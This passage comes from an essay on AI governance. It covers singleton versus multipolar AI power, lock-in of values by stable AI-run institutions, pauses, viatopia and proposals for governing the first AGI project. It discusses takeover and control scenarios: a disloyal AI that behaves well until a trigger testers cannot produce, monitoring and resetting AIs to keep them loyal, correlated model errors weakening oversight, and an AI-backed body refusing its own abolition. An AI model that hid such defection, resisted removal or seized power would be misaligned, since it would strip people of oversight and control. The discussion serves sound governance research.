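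The Columbus story also supports the case for putting one system in charge. The Portuguese experts were right that Asia was much further away than Columbus thought, and his ability to keep asking rulers until one backed him was a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas. With many centres of power, both good and bad ideas are more likely to find a backer.

Whether several systems are safer than one therefore depends on how many of them must make a mistake before it causes harm. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a disastrous plan. The table compares systems that err independently with systems that share half their risk, perhaps because they learned from the same data.

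| Arrangement | Chance of disaster if errors are independent | If half of each system's risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One system decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three systems decide by majority | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 5% |
| Any one of the three can act alone | 27% | 19% |

Three systems that check one another are safer than one, but much less so if they make the same mistakes. If each can act alone, having three is more dangerous than having one. A unanimity rule would also let any one system block a good plan by mistake, a drawback the table leaves out.

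Rost adds evidence from the political scientist James Scott, who found that the worst failures of state planning combined a drive to make society orderly, great confidence in rational planning, the power to impose a plan, and a public too weak to resist. Rost thinks a superintelligent authority would meet at least two of these conditions. He also cites Hélène Landemore's argument that groups of people who think differently can outperform individual experts, though nobody knows whether this would hold against a machine far more capable than any human.

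Having several superintelligences with different goals might expose more errors, and Rost suggests it as a way to avoid a single point of failure. By itself, it would do little about domination. Peasants living under two rival lords are not free, even if each lord prevents the other's worst abuses. They would gain some freedom only if they could take a grievance against one lord to the other and have it resolved. The machines might also gain more by cooperating with each other than by competing for human support.

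### The case for a single power

Rivals catch each other's mistakes, but they also race, fight and cut corners, which some writers consider more dangerous than any single ruler. In a blog post on world government, CWPS (2025) observes that more than a century of campaigning has failed to produce a free world federation, while technology has moved further out of human control. The international organisations that serve as stopgaps are weak and getting weaker. CWPS asks whether humanity needs a superhuman remedy.

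Bostrom gave another reason for wanting a singleton in the essay that introduced the term. Competition could gradually eliminate whatever people care about, even if nobody wants that, and humanity may need a single decision-maker to prevent it. Suppose one community spends some of its resources on music, leisure and care for the old, and as a result falls behind a more ruthless rival by 0.2 per cent a year. The rival is about seven times as large after a thousand years and about 22,000 times as large after five thousand. Even without a war, the gentler community becomes too small to matter or gives up its music to keep pace.

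The example assumes that whatever people value is a burden in competition, which is often false. Healthy, educated and contented people may be more productive, and a ruthless society may waste its gains on policing its own people. But the argument still holds if only a few values don't help a society compete. Human leisure and company may be among them if machines do most of the work.

A singleton would not be safe from decay either. Rost cites Francis Fukuyama's finding that once-effective institutions can grow rigid or fall under the control of the interests they were meant to serve, and adds that people inside an institution find such decay hard to see. A rival may notice the decay and exploit it, which at least reveals the problem, but a singleton would have no such rival. Bostrom himself recognised that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation.

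These arguments apply to different kinds of decision. Having many centres of power is useful when countries can learn from each other's mistakes, as they can in running schools. But if one country releases an engineered plague, there may be nobody left to learn from it, so a single rule has to hold everywhere. The case for a singleton is therefore strong for preventing such disasters but weak for decisions like how to run schools. Goertzel's Nanny would have power over both kinds of decision, because it would police weapons and also abolish scarcity and disease.

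### What a better machine would fix

Some of these objections weaken as the AI improves. It makes fewer errors as its judgement gets better, although people may have trouble telling a very reliable AI from one that only seems reliable. It is less likely to be captured if it recognises and refuses illegitimate orders, even from its builders. Its record is easier to trust if it is honest and helps outsiders check that record.

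Improving the machine would not reduce its domination over people. A kinder machine would interfere less but have the same power to interfere, and a more capable one would have more. Governing well is also not the same as having people's consent. However well the machine governs, people born in its second century will have had no say in its appointment, and no way to dismiss it unless its builders provided one.

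Rost instead sorts the problems by what it would take to solve them. He thinks technical progress might make a superintelligent authority accountable and open to correction, and better institutions might keep its mandate from growing and avoid a single point of failure. He thinks political philosophers need new theories of legitimacy and domination, because the existing ones assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He admits that legitimacy might become a technical problem if people could follow the machine's reasoning.

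He also considers the complaint that such a ruler is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He answers that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission, so they are not biased against every unelected body. This answer would not persuade someone who cares only about how well people's lives go, and who might see no loss in domination without interference.

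People who count being dominated by a guardian as a loss could still find one worth accepting. Suppose they value a safe future under a perfect guardian at 90 per cent of an equally safe future without one, and catastrophe at zero. A future without a guardian that carries Ord's one-in-six risk of catastrophe is then worth about 83 per cent, so the guardian is the better choice. If treaties and narrower machines could reduce the risk to one in twenty without dominating anybody, that future would be worth 95 per cent, and even a perfect guardian would be a mistake.

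## Lock-in: how a temporary arrangement could become permanent

Several researchers think advanced AI could let an institution keep both its goals and its power for millions of years. Nearly every regime in history has ended, usually against the wishes of the people running it, but these researchers think it would be unsafe to expect the same of an AI Nanny or a Long Reflection that went wrong.

### Two definitions of lock-in

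The most detailed study of how this might happen is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first released in October 2022. They contrast their definition of lock-in with Ord's in *The Precipice*, which applies when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

Ord's definition depends on whose abilities count. Suppose a machine rules the world and could easily rewrite its constitution, but its builders made sure it never would. The constitution is easy to change if the machine's abilities count, but impossible to change if only people's do. MacAskill makes a similar objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He thinks "lock-in" should cover rulers who could change society but never will, as one of its main cases, and a definition based on what is possible leaves them out.

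Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the long-run future locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes are at all likely afterwards. They measure likelihood from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and knows far more than anyone alive, but still treats things like the weather as chance. On this definition, lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if independent groups set off for the stars in different directions, it may become permanently impossible for humanity to unite.

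This definition has the opposite fault. It treats a dictator who permanently fixes his first idea the same as a thoughtful society that has considered its values for so long that it is unlikely to change them. A Long Reflection that ended with everyone persuaded by good arguments would count as lock-in, even if they all stayed willing to listen to new ones. MacAskill adds that the definition sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so lock-in becomes a matter of degree. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone another way and that last about as long as civilisation.

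Ord's definition is more useful for asking whether people are still free to turn back, while the second definition is more useful for asking where the world is going. An AI Nanny could hand over power on time and leave everyone free, but still have caused a lock-in under the second definition if two centuries of living under it had left people wanting only one kind of future.

### Storing a goal and outvoting errors

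Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make very stable institutions technically possible, even if it only matched human ability. They mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

Such an institution first needs a lasting record of its purpose. A written text can't preserve its writers' judgement for use on new questions. The Bible has lasted for thousands of years, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about organ transplants. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, either copies of its founders' brains or an AI that had spent years going through difficult cases with them. It could then run the stored mind and consult it whenever a new dilemma came up. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution.

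Stored data decays, so the institution would keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001 per cent. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about thirty, so extreme reliability requires fairly few copies.

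In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden estimated how reliably computer memory could preserve information for a billion years. At a typical error rate for memory chips, a single bit has about a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting that long without a fault. If the computer holds five copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, a whole petabyte (a million gigabytes) has about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Keeping all five copies at each of five sites, in case of earthquakes, would take 25 times the original storage. A commenter, Trammell, asked whether a civilisation that gave 96 per cent of its storage to backups would fall behind its rivals. Finnveden thought it could choose to protect only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

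Voting cannot remove a mistake that every copy makes. If a tenth of each copy's 1 per cent error rate comes from a flaw they all share, a vote among even a million copies will be wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time. In the same discussion, Dai gave the example of a civilisation that has committed itself for ever to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design that seems to yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The design in fact produces something other than pleasure, but every AI that checks the argument approves it because the argument exploits a weakness in the way they all reason.

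Today's models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

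An institution run by copies of one mind would be more exposed to a shared flaw than any group of rival models. If the flaw changed the copies' aims, they would all change together and still agree with one another, so the institution could keep its power over people while pursuing something its founders never wanted.

### Keeping the machines loyal

The institution also needs AI that is aligned with the stored goal. Nobody has solved alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think a would-be permanent regime faces an easier version of the problem than most AI developers do. It can make do with human-level AI, and it can use slow, expensive methods because it can forbid anyone else to build AI that is faster but less safe. It can also accept imperfect copies of its values, since an AI that has most of the founders' values and never dies may serve them better than a long line of human successors.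 If alignment proves too hard, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

Loyal machines might still change as they learned. An AI that works in the world has to pick up new facts and habits, and human values seem hard to separate from either. Its goals also depend on concepts that may change, as jimrandomh warned about the AI Nanny. Error correction protects data from random damage, but not from changes that come from reasoning correctly about new information.

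The proposed remedy is to give the most power to the minds that have changed least. Before a big decision, the institution would start fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and have them discuss it. It would often reset ordinary AI workers to a tested state. AI researchers who had to think about a subject for a long time would have supervisors who knew less about it and could veto anything dangerous. The institution could also test its AIs in simulated crises and, if its tools were good enough, read their thoughts.

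The tests would miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw something testers cannot produce but it would recognise at once, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could respond by closely monitoring its AIs whenever an unprecedented input appeared. If some argument kept turning them against the original goal, the institution could ban the argument, or in the extreme case stop all philosophy and all new technology. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably caught every dangerous line of reasoning. Finnveden replied that a regime could be "unreasonably conservative" and limit nearly all its AIs to narrow jobs, though he thought this a bad idea. Dai also pointed out that using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions, so a regime that banned philosophy might have to give up much of its engineering too.

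Resetting and interrogating minds in this way could be a terrible wrong if they were conscious. The 2022 paper acknowledges the problem but sets it aside, partly because unscrupulous rulers might do it anyway.

### Why the usual causes of collapse would weaken

Finnveden and his co-authors discuss four reasons states have fallen, each of which AGI might eliminate for an institution that already dominated the world.

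| Cause | Past example | Why it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lost a war after 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Succession | The economist Bryan Caplan thinks changes of leader did most to alter communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI does not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Major inventions may run out, and the dominant power could adopt any new one itself |
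| Revolt | Soldiers launch a coup or decline to stop one | Loyal machines do the soldiers' work and outnumber any rebels |

Foreign countries can unsettle a regime without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such outside pressure, and its people would have no richer and freer neighbours to envy.

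An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer if nobody aged. Immortality would therefore do little to keep a ruler in power unless something also prevented coups and wars, so the argument for lock-in depends mostly on the machines' loyalty and the regime's dominance.

Complete surveillance would be expensive but perhaps affordable. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, giving each of eight billion people their own AI watcher around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $7 trillion a year, and AGI would probably also make the world much richer.

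The regime might not need to go that far. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. A guardian for the Long Reflection would need much the same powers, since it would have to prevent catastrophes, protect itself from overthrow and hold back space settlement. A society that installed such a guardian would have created most of what lock-in requires, whatever its intentions.

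Natural disasters would be unlikely to end a locked-in arrangement. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, and nuclear-powered machines don't need plants. The authors are less sure that the arrangement would survive a cyberattack, because a single attack might spread further in a centralised world.

### How long "permanent" might be

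Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could do this by giving up economic growth and new technology altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent that this is feasible. These are estimates of whether such a society could be built, not of how likely anyone is to build one.

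Small risks add up over such periods. A regime with a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 200 years (0.995 to the power 200), and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million, and for a trillion years, about one in 1.4 trillion. If the risk is constant, the average lifetime is roughly one divided by the yearly risk, so a regime with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year would last about a million years on average, a tiny part of the time the stars will burn.

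How long a locked-in regime lasts matters when comparing lock-in with extinction, because a bad regime that ends after a million years may leave nearly all of the future for something better. Its eventual end would be little comfort to the people living under it. Nor would its end restore what it destroyed, and whatever replaces it may be no better.

The estimate changes a great deal if the risk falls over time. If the regime starts with the same 0.5 per cent yearly risk but halves it every 50 years, its chance of surviving 200 years rises from 37 to about 63 per cent, and its chance of never ending is about 61 per cent. Falling risk could let a tyranny last indefinitely, by the same arithmetic that could let humanity survive indefinitely under existential security. If some part of the risk can't be removed, however, the regime still ends eventually.

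### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks a short period of power could turn into a very long one. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to hold power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and the 20 to secure another 40. Two more doublings would bring the total to 310 years. The leaders never have to plan more than one step ahead, or even want permanent rule at the start. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to leave Earth for good.

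Finnveden and colleagues had already described a gradual route to stability, in which rulers could spread out the cost, wait for better technology and postpone deciding what to make permanent. Many would have a selfish reason to begin, because AGI could speed up invention and conflict so much that ordinary leaders would face centuries' worth of upheaval in one lifetime. Once they had paid for the surveillance and loyal machines needed to survive it, a little more stability might cost them very little.

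MacAskill's essay lists several technologies that could keep the process going. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Rulers could design new people and AIs to support the regime, so that a dictatorship would need no secret police. Individuals might also alter their own minds. A zealot, for example, could choose to be certain of his religion whatever evidence he met. Such a preference may include the wish to keep it, as when somebody chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey.

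Some of these changes could occur in a world with many powers. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. A race or an auction for them would then decide the distribution of power for as long as the stars lasted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse add that advanced AI might let countries make promises they could never take back, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would badly harm them.

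The point of no return might come before the technology for permanent rule exists. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have passed it without knowing. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and has AI enforce those values, the founders will have steered the very long-run future. The example depends on several uncertain steps, but it shows that lock-in can begin without a tyrant.

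From its first day, an AI Nanny would have advantages that MacAskill's leaders have to win over decades. It would not age, it would resist changes to its goals, and it would control the police. It would also have to be very stable. For a 90 per cent chance of completing 200 years, its chance of falling in any year could be at most about 0.05 per cent. If its handover clause then failed, a Nanny with the same yearly risk would have an even chance of lasting another 1,300 years. Making the Nanny fragile would not solve this, because it might then collapse in year 50 and release every danger it had been holding back. The designers would need a Nanny that was hard for rivals to overthrow but easy for its rightful supervisors to remove, and those supervisors would have to stay independent of it for two centuries.

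A Long Reflection could become permanent even without a ruler. Suppose that ending it requires the consent of 90 per cent of humanity, and that each century 2 per cent of the people with unaltered minds modify themselves so that they will always want it to continue. If nobody dies, the modified people make up more than 11 per cent of the population after six centuries, which is enough to prevent the reflection from ever ending by agreement. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule against settling the stars or setting up a world government. A reflection meant to keep options open would therefore have to restrict permanent changes to people's own values, and perhaps to their children's, as strictly as it restricts settling the stars.

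In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) also hopes the process can work in humanity's favour. He suggests that a one-month pause in AI development, or a temporary world constitution, could give people time to see that they needed longer. A commenter replied that a series of ever longer constitutions looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. Whether it would be depends on how easily people could refuse the next extension, which may change as those in charge gain experience and power.

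### Competition and aliens

In his 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson thinks MacAskill has confused a single immortal power taking over the world with competition gradually making the fittest values the most common. He doubts the first. Immortality does not produce a takeover, since we can easily imagine a world of immortals competing with one another. It does not fix values either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values change a great deal, and software that never ages still becomes unusable as everything around it changes.

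These comparisons weaken the claim that immortality is enough for lock-in, but the 2022 paper relies on much more than immortality. A city can't restart its founders to check whether it still follows their intentions, and nobody spends heavily to keep old software exactly as it was. Hanson's better point is that an AI's values may not be separable from the rest of its thinking, in which case it could not simply protect its goals and go on learning. The supervisors and resets that Finnveden and his co-authors propose are meant to deal with that possibility, but no one has tried such methods on machines as capable as the ones they describe.

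Whether anyone could take over is more uncertain. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce permanent control, the one in which a single AI improves so fast that it overpowers everybody, and he considers it unlikely. A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection decided the outcome. MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers both. He expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into dominance for one country or alliance. If it doesn't, AI-enforced treaties or strong defences might freeze a balance of power. If neither happens, competition continues and no one's values are safe. That would rule out this kind of lock-in, but it could also wear away whatever people care about.

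Hanson adds that a power ruling all of Earth's civilisation would still meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would be locked in for ever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a very long lock-in, and expect contact to be billions of years away. But a billion years is five million times the 200-year term of an AI Nanny. Alien contact makes a trillion-year regime less likely, but it would come too late to prevent a million-year one.

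Hanson's objection to central power applies more directly to the Long Reflection. He guesses that values will converge much faster if central bodies regulate competition than if nobody does. The authority MacAskill wants, strong enough to hold back change and keep nations from growing too large, could become the immortal power he fears. Hanson complains that MacAskill does not even consider this risk in his book. By 2025 MacAskill was listing world government among the factors that make lock-in more likely, because it would face no outside competition.

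### Lock-in without a ruler

People might also settle on one set of beliefs because they all consult the same AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between people and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model learns what people think, repeats it to them, and then learns from the people it has influenced. Someone who hears their own opinion from a chatbot may take it as independent confirmation, and so count the same evidence twice.

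They first built a mathematical model of one AI and *N* − 1 people who are all trying to estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. The people talk only to the AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the double counting of evidence compounds as beliefs pass back and forth, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

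The theorem does not show how wrong the answer will be, and the threshold depends heavily on how the AI combines opinions. Suppose it averages them, so that each person gets a weight of 1/(*N* − 1). The group's size then cancels out, and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. In that case people go wrong only if they trust the AI more than themselves, which they may do if it is much cleverer than they are.

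Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people consulting an "authority" that learned its views from them. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Within 200 rounds, the group's opinions on each topic clustered near one end of a 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average had started close to the middle. The result held across eight runs, but the same model simulated all the people and the authority, and they received no new evidence that could correct them.

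To study real behaviour, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's own messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion, and tested two predictions.

| Prediction | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Variety falls over time | It fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo |
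| The trend turns downward when a new version of a model arrives | It did so at all three dates with data, though other measures disagreed about one of them |

In a further test, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users to check that the changes were not caused by different people joining. The effect of new versions was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two. They call their evidence early and say they don't know what caused the drops. Less varied messages are also very different from a permanent false belief. The study provides some evidence that the loop exists, but much weaker evidence that it ends in lock-in.

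Who sets the AI's values may matter too. In the mathematical model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the values a developer builds into an AI pull different subcultures together even when they hardly influence one another. The paper also suggests that lock-in may be harder for a whole society to escape than for an individual, because the norms people would use to correct themselves have also shifted.

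A Long Reflection in which everyone used one AI adviser could reach a false consensus even if the adviser mostly repeated people's own views back to them. People could guard against this by having some communities reflect without the adviser and comparing conclusions afterwards, though agreement would be informative only if the communities had stayed out of contact for long enough.

### When lock-in is worth having

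A society that refuses to make anything permanent may still end up in a permanent state. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability is about 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99.99 per cent after ten thousand. A very long reflection would therefore need active protection against the worst of these states.

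*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill on what he calls the "lock-in paradox": some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Candidates include basic human rights, a rule that nobody may create a government its subjects cannot remove, and a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, since a single failure there could end every other option. Such rules close off a few futures to protect many others. The same mechanisms could also impose one religion for ever, which would close off far more futures than it protected.

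Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could resist coups, invasions and random drift but still change if a majority fairly voted for it. Its AI systems would have to recognise a real vote and accept the result even if it went against them. They would also need to detect whether someone had designed the voters to agree.

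As with Ord's constitution for humanity, the weak point is that a body strong enough to enforce such rules might refuse to obey an amendment abolishing it. People would therefore need to be able to disarm that body without its consent.

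## Keeping options open without a single ruler

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would keep power divided among states, companies and voters, so there would be no world ruler to disarm later. They aim to gain time for reflection or to keep dangerous AI in check. Most are weakest on enforcement, the one job Goertzel's AI Nanny was well equipped to do.

### Viatopia

MacAskill wrote his Forethought essay on viatopia because companies are racing to build superintelligence and hardly anyone has described what should come after it. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism and protopianism. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, which he thinks has gone too badly in the past to try again. Protopianism is the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for what the philosopher Karl Popper earlier called "piecemeal engineering". Its followers have no final goal. They solve the most urgent problem, then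 move on to the next. MacAskill sees a lot to like in this, but thinks it is not enough when many huge problems arrive together. For example, a government might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain security and wisdom. Someone who only tackles the most urgent problem may choose the faster cures and lose more in the long run.

Viatopia is meant to give such a government a direction without specifying an end state. A teenager who does not know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help, and MacAskill looks for the equivalent for a society. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", the things rational people want whatever their other aims, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the means to avoid war,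 gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Its debates should favour better arguments over time, and its decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. It should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He offers the list as an illustration and expects to revise it.

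The Long Reflection would meet most of these conditions, but other societies might too, which is why MacAskill now treats it as one version of viatopia. A society that kept growing economically and never agreed to a formal pause would qualify if it stayed able to change course. This makes viatopia easier to defend against the charge of stagnation, but also harder to test, because nobody can confirm that a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what that future would be like. The conditions can also conflict, since arrangements that are hard to overturn rule out some futures, and greater technological ability makes catastrophes easier to cause.

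One reader of the essay asked for a case in which viatopians and protopians would act differently, since both want people to be healthy, rich and safe. Space law may be one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space treaties that would make any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. The clause solves no current problem, so a protopian has little reason to pursue it. A viatopian would want it now, while adopting it requires almost no sacrifice and few people would object.

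The same reader thought markets might be the best route to viatopia. Economists can prove that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Governments would then only have to break up monopolies and tax harm to third parties. Another reader replied that such an outcome may still be terrible. If one person owned everything and eight billion people owned nothing, any gift to the poor would leave the owner with less, so this world would meet the same condition. Reaching a good outcome might take an enormous redistribution of wealth, which would contribute more to the result than the markets would. The first reader largely agreed, but thought it was better to start from existing tax and competition law than from scratch. That seems right, though competition law works only if the government is stronger than the companies it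 regulates.

The first reader also proposed keeping many kinds of civilisation going and helping those whose members have better lives to grow fastest. MacAskill's 2022 version of the Long Reflection relied on migration for a similar purpose. Both ideas require someone to supervise, because otherwise the most ruthless civilisation might grow fastest instead of the one with the best lives.

### A month at a time

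In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill hopes to put lock-in escape velocity to good use. The country leading in AI could start by pausing development of its most capable systems for one month. If its lead was comfortable, it could still be ahead afterwards. Each decision to extend the pause would draw on new evidence and on better AI advice than anyone has now.

A constitution could develop in the same way. Delegates from every country would have a month to settle matters such as who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have. If they needed longer, they could adopt a one-year constitution and keep negotiating. MacAskill thinks the whole process might take months if people trusted AI advisers, or thousands of years if they insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

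How long such a pause lasts depends heavily on how often it must be renewed, because each renewal is a chance to end it. Suppose each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing. A pause renewed every month must pass 119 votes to last ten years, and has almost no chance of doing so. If the first term is a month and each later term is twice as long as the one before, six renewals are enough, and the chance rises to 53 per cent. But the seventh term would then last more than five years, and people who changed their minds early in it would have to wait years to vote again.

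A commenter on the post pointed out that bootstrapping differs from a power grab because rulers who entrench themselves want more power throughout, whereas people who pause to think may change their minds about pausing. There is therefore no clear reason to expect the terms to lengthen. Another commenter liked the idea but thought it might be hard to sell. People who want AI to advance quickly could see a one-month pause as a trick to get an indefinite one, especially when its supporters openly say it may turn into one.

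MacAskill has also sketched a specific occasion for the first pause, which Forethought describes as an international convention that meets when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would declare the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technology, including AI itself, so much that centuries' worth of problems may arise within months or years. The United States would have promised beforehand to stop frontier AI development for a month at that point and host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

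The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the final decisions, as it did on most of the United Nations charter. He argues that politicians can act more easily on one declared moment than on a gradual acceleration, and that a month is short enough for a leading country to spare.

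He admits that the treaties might have no force if the United States soon became powerful enough to ignore them. He answers that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the convention could put further AI development under joint control. The plan also works only if the intelligence explosion happens at a moderate speed. If it took days, it would be over before the delegates met, while ordinary politics could cope with one that took decades.

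Choosing the moment may be harder than he suggests. It has to come before one country can defy all the others, but late enough for politicians to believe in the danger. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this appears to be speeding up development. Burnham read the letter out to a parliamentary committee, in an exchange the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A panel could reasonably call this the start of an explosion, or wait because the institute says it is highly uncertain how far the process will go.

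Other researchers would begin with a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states stop dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep the safe applications they already have. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the institute where Muehlhauser and Salamon criticised the AI Nanny. States would enforce the agreement, doing much of the Nanny's job. Like the Long Reflection, the halt would end when people met a condition, which might never happen.

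### The first AGI project as a government

A country that paused and then resumed could still end up ruling everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, explains how this could happen without anyone planning it.

Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whom or what it obeys. Even if the builders give it a written constitution, somebody has to settle unclear cases and approve amendments, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and, by default, the systems the AGI built. If those systems soon became superintelligent, the project might be able to automate nearly all of the economy, raise a robot army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide whether to give power back.

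MacAskill and Hadshar call some of this speculative. It depends on AI improving very fast, for a long time, and mostly inside one organisation. A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could watch it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition that included the main chip-making countries would be harder to restrain.

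They draw several tentative conclusions about the first AGI project:

- A government should lead it, since companies have no experience of governing political power and a chief executive might become a dictator.
- Several countries should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- The members should be democracies.
- The arrangement should expire after a set number of years.
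- Each member should have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that large countries have more.
- Countries outside should receive large benefits and believable promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

They say the possibility of world government makes these features more attractive, but they don't offer an overall verdict. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, however, MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to a purely American one, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations.

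The fixed votes are meant to deal with digital minds. If every citizen had one vote, a country could win control by creating a billion digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robot carers to raise a billion biological ones. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed votes avoid both problems but, as MacAskill and Hadshar recognise, can become unfair. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one then grows tenfold for innocent reasons, each person in the larger country has a tenth as much say as each person in the other.

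The expiry date would let members correct the weights. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought, its members signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

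Intelsat's members could renegotiate fairly safely because controlling a satellite network did not let any member disarm the others. The board of an AGI project might have that power by the time its mandate ran out. Members who did well under the old voting weights could refuse to change them, and an AGI that obeyed a majority of the board would support them. This is a milder form of the AI Nanny's handover problem, because the term is a few years instead of 200 and several governments with different interests would have reason to insist on the deadline. It would help if the AGI also stopped obeying the board on that date unless the members had agreed on a successor.

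### One ruler, hundreds of millions or eight billion

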